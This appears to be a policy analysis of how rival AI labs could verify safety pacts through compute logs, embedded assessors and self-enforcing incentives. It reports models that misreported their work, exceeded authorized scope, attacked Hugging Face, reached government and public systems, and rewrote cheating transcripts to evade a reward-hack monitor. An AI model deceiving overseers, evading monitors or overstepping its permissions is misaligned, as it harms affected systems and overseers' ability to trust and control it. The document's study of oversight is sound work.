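| This run produced the released model | A match between the final checkpoint and the model that customers use |
| The lab ran no other large training job | A complete list of chips and an explanation for all their time |
| The data and rewards were safe | Nothing in the log alone |
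| The lab built the model for a harmless purpose | Nothing in the log |

A log can show total compute with or without the computing that generated training data, but the parties have to choose which figure counts. To prove dates, a lab has to send the auditor hashes of its records regularly. Each hash proves that a record existed by the time the auditor received the hash, so a lab that sends one every day cannot write a false history months later.

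Proving that a run happened is easier than proving that none did. To confirm a pause, the auditor has to account for every listed chip and be confident that the lab has no others. If the lab used its chips for customers during the pause, the log should show that work, and the auditor could repeat some of it. Small experiments would be harder to classify, because a lab could split a forbidden run into many jobs and describe each as an experiment. Shavit would require every run to start from random numbers that the auditor can reproduce, which would stop the lab from secretly continuing from where an earlier job ended.

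Auditors can use a log to answer narrow questions about data. The log identifies what the model trained on, so a program could search that data for a specific kind of material, such as code for attacking computers. Liu and Sharma's method can test whether a run included or excluded particular data. Auditors could also check the reward code to see whether a lab had trained a model on the content of the model's private reasoning, a practice that METR credited OpenAI with avoiding. But no search can establish that the data were safe in general, or that a sensible-looking reward will not teach a model to cheat.

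A model's purpose is even harder to prove from compute logs. Training a model to find security flaws so that engineers can fix them may take the same chips and time, and nearly the same data, as training one to exploit them. An auditor could verify every figure in the log without learning why the lab did the run.

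## What stays private inside a lab, and why?

An auditor who checked every line of a lab's compute log would still not know how the lab's models did in its own tests, what the lab rewarded them for during training, or which of them it plans to release. Labs choose which test results to publish, and a result means little to someone who doesn't know how the staff ran the test. Training choices are trade secrets, and a lab makes thousands of them. Nobody can prove a lab's release plans until it acts on them, and it may change them before then. Some facts about a lab are unknown even to its own staff.

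### Models and tests that outsiders do not see

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report, its periodic account of the dangers its models pose. The report revealed an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using it heavily for coding and other work, and Anthropic had no plan to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory models it does not intend to release.

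Even after the disclosure, it was hard to say how far ahead Model 2 was. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that it scored only 1.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, on a broad capability index. He equates that to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. He guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 many general skills because it wanted the model for internal work. If a pact limited how fast capabilities could grow, Anthropic could cite the index gap and a worried rival could cite the research test. The rival would have neither figure if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

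OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after it failed the company's tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the task it had permission for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name.

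Rivals could therefore learn that the results were bad enough to cancel a release, but not how bad they were or what threshold OpenAI had set. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains the trade-off Jain described, in which OpenAI had to weigh a model's persistence on difficult tasks against the risk that it would do something unauthorized to finish them. Another lab could have seen the same scores, judged the trade-off differently and released the model, and both labs could truthfully say they had tested it.

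Published results also come mostly from models that passed. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports how well the released model stays within its authorized scope, but the press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra's failure contain no scores. A competitor who judged OpenAI by its system cards would see steadier improvement than OpenAI's own staff did. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Outsiders don't know which two tests its predecessor failed, so they can't look up how the new model did on them.

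### Why a test result is hard to share

Labs have some good reasons for keeping their evaluations to themselves. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic explains that it removed text that would make misuse easier, and commercially sensitive text whose publication would not benefit the public enough to justify it. Secrecy also protects the tests. Anthropic points out in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a model trained on a safety evaluation may learn to do well on it without behaving any better elsewhere. Anthropic keeps published tests out of its training data by searching for canary strings, distinctive bits of text that test makers insert so that developers can find copies. A lab that shared an unpublished test with a rival would have to trust the rival to filter it out too.

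An outsider who obtained the scores would still need to know how hard the testers had tried. Anthropic's April report describes a test of its monitor for reward hacks, cases in which a model earns its reward by cheating. Staff took cheating transcripts that the monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to look less suspicious. When the model had one attempt at each transcript, the monitor still caught every type of cheating often enough to rate it as a severe problem. Staff then gave the model up to ten rounds of five attempts and let it read the monitor's reasoning between rounds. This time, about 40% of the cheats fell below the threshold for a severe rating. A lab could truthfully publish either result. Anthropic considered the second test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models to evade the monitor, but a rival might reasonably care more about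 the second result.

The same applies to tests of dangerous abilities. For most of its tests of Mythos Preview's ability to act covertly, Anthropic did not give the model extra training to bring out its full ability. In one of them, staff optimized the prompt for stealth and also tried a version of the model trained to refuse less, which did no better. Readers need these details to judge how much to trust the result, and a lab can easily leave them out.

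Some published scores are wrong at first. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had configured the evaluation incorrectly. OpenAI found and reported the mistake itself.

### Training choices

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from environments, which are simulated tasks with code that scores each attempt. Labs guard the details closely. Anthropic cut several passages about training from its April report to protect its intellectual property. Even without secrecy, a lab's training choices would be hard to disclose in full, because they are spread over so many environments that even its managers may not know them all.

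Anthropic and OpenAI both try to avoid training a model on its private reasoning, also called its chain of thought (CoT), by hiding that reasoning from the scoring code, but both have accidentally broken this rule. Anthropic reported in April that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the scoring code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. The affected environments involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and some science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the final model, but thinks it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep secrets.

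*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, criticizes the company's procedures. An earlier fault had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples while Anthropic was training Opus 4.6, and a miscommunication had exposed it in Opus 4. Redwood speculates that many teams build environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It thinks reading 100 random examples of what the scoring code received would probably have exposed the larger error. That error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance of finding at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92^100, or more than 99.9%. With 0.01% affected, the chance is about 1%. Redwood believes the smaller fault could still have influenced the model, partly because it came near the end of training.

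The same article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, since its models seemed quite willing to describe their misbehavior in their reasoning. OpenAI later built software to detect the mistake, ran it on past training runs and found that the mistake had affected several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Outside experts had drawn a sensible but wrong conclusion from the models' behavior, and OpenAI had not known about the mistake either.

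OpenAI then let Redwood Research comment on a draft of its findings. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the error had raised. The remaining doubt depended on the size of the training run, which is a trade secret. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the scoring model that could see the reasoning had graded 1.5% of episodes. Suppose that in 0.1% of those the model had mentioned a wish for power and received a lower score for it. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, which the review suggests is possible, 150 million tokens of training would have discouraged the model from admitting such a wish.

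Whether that is enough to change a model depends on how much RL OpenAI did and how easily such a habit is trained away. OpenAI did not publish the amount of RL because it is commercially sensitive. The reviewer put the chance that the error had taught the models to leave out such warning signs at perhaps 3%, but wrote that the published evidence would not convince anyone who suspected OpenAI of choosing what to report. A competitor in a pact might well suspect that, and asking for the missing number would mean asking for a valuable commercial secret.

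### Intentions

A release plan is one kind of private intention. A rival that had seen OpenAI's schedule before the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra were complete would have learned that the model was due in October, which was no longer true by the end of September.

Labs also write down some of their intentions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were not adequate, but a rewritten version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

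Anyone can compare the two versions, so the change in the text is observable and provable. But the text doesn't show whether Anthropic would have paused under the old policy, or how large a lead it now considers significant. The new condition also makes Anthropic's conduct depend on its estimate of other labs' capabilities, and those labs may have strong unreleased models. If two labs adopted the same condition and each overestimated the other, neither would think its lead was large enough to pause.

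Vague wording was common before this change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who would decide. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. When a company doesn't publish its reasons for a change, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it learned something or gave in to pressure.

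thezvi concludes that he should take such policies seriously but not literally. He expects a lab that crosses one of its thresholds in a seemingly harmless way to rewrite the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects a lab with an obviously dangerous model to act as if it had crossed a threshold even when it had not. If he is right, a rival learns less from the policy than it would from knowing the people who interpret it.

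A lab's stated position can also change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic was insisting its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each position, but a competitor that planned around its mid-August position would have been relying on one that lasted about a month.

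A lab may sincerely intend to apply a safeguard and still fail to do so. In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone make biological weapons. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports, citing the company's August risk report, that the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. A rival that tested the public product during those eleven months would presumably have found the filters working.

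### Facts the lab does not know

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which METR also investigated, the company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. For the four days after the announcement, OpenAI could have told its competitors in good faith that it knew of no serious incident involving its models.

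Another case took much longer to surface. In June, an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal, and the company learned of it only in August. Free Press Journal says the agent reached Australia's health system database. OpenAI has been reviewing what its newer models did during testing and, according to Rai, has warned that it may find more incidents.

Anthropic was also slow to notice that an open internet connection let its own models reach real systems during tests. thezvi writes that the models had this access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic discovered it only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

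Better monitoring can shorten the delay. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be working offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

Monitoring creates a problem for any pact that counts incidents. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a lab that does not look for incidents has none to report. If rivals treated a long list of incidents as evidence of carelessness, they would punish the lab with the best monitoring.

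Other facts are unknown because the evidence does not exist yet. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI announced, after its own tests, that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic admits that when it first let its staff use Mythos Preview, it did not know how much risk the model posed. Monitoring had found some cheating during training, but Anthropic could not tell how that would carry over to real work, and the most worrying behavior appeared only once employees were using the model on complex tasks. An adjudicator with access to every file at Anthropic on the first day of internal use would not have found out how risky the model was. A pact can require a lab to run certain tests before internal use begins, but those tests may not find every risk.

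### What outsiders can conclude from silence

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to find out whether the companies had kept them. They divided the commitments into 30 narrower items and gave a company a point for each item that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had satisfied. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

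The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights from theft, with an average score of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The results section gives an average of 22.9%, but the company scores listed there fit the 17% in the abstract.) The score covered cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Only Anthropic had published evidence of an insider-threat programme.

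A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have taken measures without disclosing them. The companies had promised to protect their model weights but not to publish how, and a detailed description could help someone steal them. Some also develop few models, so they have less to protect.

A little probability shows how much the reason for silence matters. Let a be the chance that a company has acted on an item, and d the chance that a company that has acted publishes good evidence of it. Then

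chance of a zero = 1 − a × d

chance that a company with a zero has acted anyway = a(1 − d) ÷ (1 − a × d).

An average score of 17% could mean that 17% of companies protected their weights and all of them published the evidence, or that every company protected its weights and only 17% published the evidence. Suppose an observer initially thinks a company is as likely as not to have protected its weights. If only one in ten companies that protect their weights publish evidence, a score of zero lowers the observer's estimate from 50% to 47%. If nine in ten publish it, a zero lowers the estimate to 9%.

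A low score on weight security is weak evidence of neglect, because companies have good reason to keep their security measures private. A low score on rewards for outsiders who report flaws is much stronger evidence, because a company has to advertise such rewards if it wants anyone to send in reports. The average score on rewards was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero.

A point does not prove good conduct either. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with organisations that combat child exploitation, while noting that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of material that exploits children. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be sufficient, and suggest that companies report on each commitment, for example six months after signing. If the 2023 commitments had required such a report, anyone could have seen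 that a company that published nothing had broken its promise.

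## Can outside assessors turn private facts into provable ones?

When a company reports on its own promises, it also chooses the evidence. An assessor who works inside the lab can check the records directly, and some labs have started to allow this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, describes "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators get roughly an employee's access to the lab's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work on site in a similar way. An assessor can learn private facts this way, but whether anyone else can rely on them depends on what the lab lets the assessor publish.

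### The first assessments

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester working from outside would probably have missed it. METR did not report checking whether Anthropic's staff reviewed the monitors' alerts in time.

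For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models of four rivals, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' private reasoning. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the labs had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Members of a pact would want something like this, because one organisation examined competitors over the same month. But Charnock and colleagues note that labs differ in how thoroughly they track their own internal use of compute, and an assessor cannot confirm a cap on compute from records that a lab never kept.

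METR and Redwood Research did two overlapping pieces of work at OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the first, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each organisation sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site and gave them devices that stayed on the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI later told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

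The second was the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first invited the three researchers for two days and eventually gave them six. Charnock and colleagues estimated that the material included about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries on the agents' message board. At one minute per entry, reading the message board alone would have taken a person 20,000 hours, or about ten working years. The researchers therefore had AI agents do much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in API credits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as writing that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers also could not question the model involved, and they estimated that the transcripts omitted about 10% of the agents' activity. Their report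 is much better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, but they could not rule out misconduct in the part of the record they never saw.

### What Anthropic has set up since September

Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded assessors on 12 September. Six days later, the company announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

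On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the terms. The six members have company computers, office space and the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal the redacted content.

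METR is the only organisation at this level. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's best-known findings about Anthropic come from a separate project that began before the pledge. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR studied internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi notes that an earlier estimate, without the newest internal models, was about 1.7, a correction no rival could have made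 alone.

In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, acknowledged that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check. He still thought they were the right decision.

Even so, METR was able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed low catastrophic risk, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A rival with only Anthropic's report would not have known that an informed outsider doubted part of it.

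### Following one claim through OpenAI's process

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November for what it calls a first phase.

| Assessor | Assignment | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest RL run | One run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is still under discussion |
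| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after pretraining | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes at length, are the most detailed. Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The first claim is an example of how much an assessor has to work through before the public learns anything.

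For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions during training, and behavior that its monitors flagged. It will also give Apollo the computing power to run its own tests. But Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. This matters because one badly designed training environment could make the claim false. An assessor working from selected evidence could easily miss an error as rare as the one that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples at Anthropic.

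Apollo can also question the people who ran the training, but OpenAI chooses which ones. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo can ask OpenAI to approve more people.

Suppose an approved researcher tells Apollo that, for two weeks in the spring, a scoring program gave higher marks to models that concealed their mistakes. Apollo cannot publish this on the researcher's word alone. It can look for the scoring program in the training records, and if it finds it, Apollo has established the fact for itself. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for a formal attestation, a statement confirming the fact. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits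 its conclusions, but it cannot repeat what the researcher said.

A reader would then know that Apollo had asked about something to do with training and that OpenAI would not confirm it. The researcher may have been right or misremembered, or OpenAI's lawyers may have objected to the wording. A refusal is more informative if OpenAI routinely attests to similar facts, so a rival would learn more from a refusal in the tenth report than from one in the first.

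OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It could therefore conclude publicly that training encouraged subversion without publishing the evidence.

### Is this employee-like access?

Sam Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment and give independent evaluators employee-like access. Many safety researchers thought the November terms fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. thezvi welcomed the assessments but pointed out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which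 he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. This is the most damaging criticism for a pact between labs, because its terms would be promises about practices.

Some of the critics had worked on such arrangements inside OpenAI. Tomek Korbak was its technical contact for the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI has since fired him and two other safety researchers. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Thezvi thinks the firings may discourage other staff from speaking to assessors, whether or not they were justified.

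OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, pointed to procedures for approving more staff and obtaining statements about things assessors learn informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI also tied the programme to the White House Accord, which calls only for independent assessment of safety controls.

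Both descriptions can be accurate, because the access may be deep enough to test one claim about one training run and still be far less than an employee has. An employee who notices something odd in an unrelated project can ask about it, but an assessor with an agreed scope may never see it. Apollo Research had argued in late September that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access", so it probably accepted less than it wanted.

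### What a rival gains, and what an adjudicator still lacks

A rival that trusts the assessor gains a statement from someone with no obvious reason to flatter the lab. Its value depends on how likely the assessor was to find a breach. Let b be the rival's initial estimate of the chance that the lab broke a term, and s the chance that the assessor would find a breach if there was one. If the assessor never reports a breach that did not happen, then

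chance of a breach after a clean report = b(1 − s) ÷ (1 − b × s).

Suppose the probability of a breach, b, is 30% before an assessment. A clean report lowers it to 18% if the assessor would catch half of all breaches, and to 4% if the assessor would catch nine in ten. Outsiders can only guess this detection rate, s, so it helps when assessors publish how long they had, whom they met and what they could not see.

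An adjudicator has a harder time. If Apollo reported a breach and OpenAI denied it, the adjudicator would have Apollo's conclusion and some redacted passages, but OpenAI would still hold the underlying files. The METR and Redwood researchers at OpenAI had no files of their own to produce, because their devices never left the building. They wrote a 61-page report for the company, but the public got only a broad summary.

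A court could order someone to hand over the full report. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. An arbitrator chosen by the labs would have that power only if the pact granted it. The assessor could help by keeping hashes of the key records, as an auditor of compute logs would.

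A developer's attestation may be more useful to an adjudicator than the assessor's opinion. If OpenAI confirms in writing that a scoring program ran on certain dates, a court could use that against the company much as it could use a signed filing, which gives OpenAI a reason to refuse to confirm it.

A pact could avoid much of this difficulty by making the assessor's finding the test of compliance. Building contracts often work this way, with the client owing a payment once an architect certifies the work. A lab would then have broken the term if the named assessor said so. The underlying fact would stay private, but anyone could prove the assessor's finding by producing the report.

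However, the assessor would have to answer yes or no, and honest experts often cannot. METR called the crossing of Anthropic's threshold in July "plausible". In November Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read its newer report and Anthropic's policy as showing that another threshold, for dramatic acceleration of research, had already been crossed, while Anthropic was still telling investors that it might meet that threshold soon. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an adjudicator who saw everything might not have settled the matter.

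### Who controls the report?

Labs have kept very different powers over what assessors publish. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could redact anything not already public (METR, 2026).

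| Work | What the lab could do to the public text | What the assessor could say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot at OpenAI, July–August | Redact sensitive information | Nothing about the redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, July–August | Redact any non-public information | The scope and terms of the work |
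| Jurkovic and colleagues' review for METR, October | Veto or redact any part | That Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | Whether its findings depended on redacted material |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Redact only narrow, agreed categories | Whether it thought the redactions justified |
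| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Request redaction of confidential information | How the redactions affected its conclusions |

The last column matters more to a rival than the middle one, because if an assessor can say that a redaction removed something important, the rival knows to discount the published conclusion. In OpenAI's monitoring pilot, readers could not tell whether the summary left out a minor detail or the worst finding. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

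Charnock and colleagues recommend that the lab have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information and that the evaluator keep editorial control. They want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, including any recommendations the lab has not yet addressed. They also mention an exit clause that could let a lab withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything. That might persuade a nervous lab to take part, but in a pact it would let a lab that had broken a term leave just before its partners found out. The partners would have to agree to treat a withdrawal as a breach.

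### Money, independence and the next employer

Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it for money or operations. METR comes close to meeting this standard. According to NDTV, it is funded by donations and takes no payment from labs, but it accepts access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The cost of analysing the Hugging Face attack suggests that such tokens can be worth a great deal to a nonprofit. A lab that disliked a report could also decline to invite METR back.

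The other assessors have closer commercial ties to the industry. Accenture makes its money helping businesses use AI. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining models, will do work that thezvi compares to a contract for OpenAI. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests some independence. Anthropic concedes there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. If labs in a pact paid into a common fund, no single lab could cut off an assessor for reporting a breach, but together they could still choose a lenient one.

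CNA reports that AI companies fear assessors will carry secrets to rivals, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Certain senior American bank examiners must similarly wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that with a strict enough cooling-off period, an assessor could pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to leave for a rival directly.

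Outside assessors may find misconduct, and a court may demand their notes. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments could expose well-meaning labs to legal risk while shielding labs that refuse them. California's lawsuit uses OpenAI's own admissions, which makes that fear reasonable. A pact that required every member to accept the same assessment would remove the advantage of refusing, at least among its members.

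### Who hears about a problem, and how soon?

Charnock and colleagues list four ways to handle a serious finding: the lab and the evaluator can have no formal procedure, or the evaluator can take the finding to a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent oversight body such as the board, or a government. They recommend starting with the senior employee and going to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the concern is serious or remains unresolved. They would involve governments later, in particularly serious cases that the lab's own oversight had failed to fix. None of these options includes telling rival labs, so a pact that relies on an assessor has to let the assessor notify the pact's adjudicator directly, probably without the details.

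The paper mentions checking compliance with future pacing commitments as a possible use of embedded assessments, but focuses on the risks of internal AI use. Its recommendation that assessments run continuously would matter even more for a pause. A six-week pause could fall between two quarterly reports, so an assessor who saw a forbidden run start in the first week might not tell the public until the pause was over.

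The assessor would also need more access than any of OpenAI's four assignments clearly provides. METR's current assignment covers a single RL run that OpenAI has agreed to open up. To confirm a pause, METR would need to check all of OpenAI's computing, at times METR chose. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as an option, but OpenAI's published terms don't mention them.

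## Which safety terms can rest on facts that rivals see but cannot prove?

Labs can notice some breaches without an assessor. If one lab releases a model before an agreed date, its competitors know the same day and can stop keeping their own side of the agreement. A term is self-enforcing when each lab keeps it because breaking it would end cooperation worth more to that lab than the breach. Nobody has to prove a breach to an adjudicator, but the labs have to notice breaches fairly reliably and expect the cooperation to last long enough to be worth protecting.

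Bull (1987), in *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts*, showed that an unwritten bargain between an employer and its workers can hold because of reputations inside the firm, without depending on the firm's reputation among job-seekers. Agreements between labs could similarly depend on the labs' reputations with one another, since a breach that only competitors' engineers recognise will do little harm to a lab's public image.

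Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, worked out how large such a promise can be. An employer offers a bonus for good work that she can recognise but a court cannot. If she withholds the bonus after the worker has done the work, he never trusts her again, and she loses the profit V she would have made in each later period. With an interest rate of r per period, those profits are worth V/r today, so she pays a bonus b only if V/r is at least b. In their example, the ideal bonus is 1. An employer with an interest rate of 5% can credibly promise that amount. At 7% she can promise at most about 0.89, and at 10% she cannot credibly promise any bonus.

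### When does it pay to comply?

The same reasoning works for two labs, except that a rival sometimes misses a breach and sometimes sees one that did not happen. Each lab earns c per period while both comply. A lab that cheats while the other complies earns d in that period, and after the pact breaks down each earns p per period. The pact is worth having when c is greater than p, and cheating is tempting when d is greater than c. Both labs value a gain next period at δ times the same gain now (90% if δ = 0.9). An alarm occurs with probability q if one lab has cheated and with probability f if neither has.

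Under the harshest rule, the first alarm ends the pact for good. Life without the pact is then worth P = p ÷ (1 − δ) to each lab, and life with it is worth

V = c + δ[(1 − f)V + fP].

Subtracting P gives what a lab loses when the pact ends:

V − P = (c − p) ÷ (1 − δ(1 − f)).

Cheating once brings an extra d − c immediately and raises the chance of losing V − P from f to q. Complying therefore pays if

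δ(q − f)(c − p) ÷ (1 − δ(1 − f)) ≥ d − c.

The left side of the condition is the deterrent and the right side is the temptation. Nobody has measured these payoffs for AI labs, so the numbers in this example are invented. With c = 3, d = 5, p = 1, δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the temptation is 2.

| Chance of a false alarm per period (f) | Deterrent | Does the pact hold? | Average periods until a false alarm ends it |
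|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | Yes | Never |
| 5% | 5.6 | Yes | 20 |
| 10% | 3.8 | Yes | 10 |
| 15% | 2.7 | Yes | 7 |
| 20% | 1.9 | No | 5, if both labs complied anyway |

False alarms do more damage than missed breaches because they weaken the deterrent in two ways. They narrow the gap between the risk of cheating and the risk of complying, and they shorten the life of the pact, so a lab has less to lose by cheating. With no false alarms, the labs would need to catch only about 11% of breaches, compared with 31% at a false-alarm rate of 10% and 51% at a rate of 20%.

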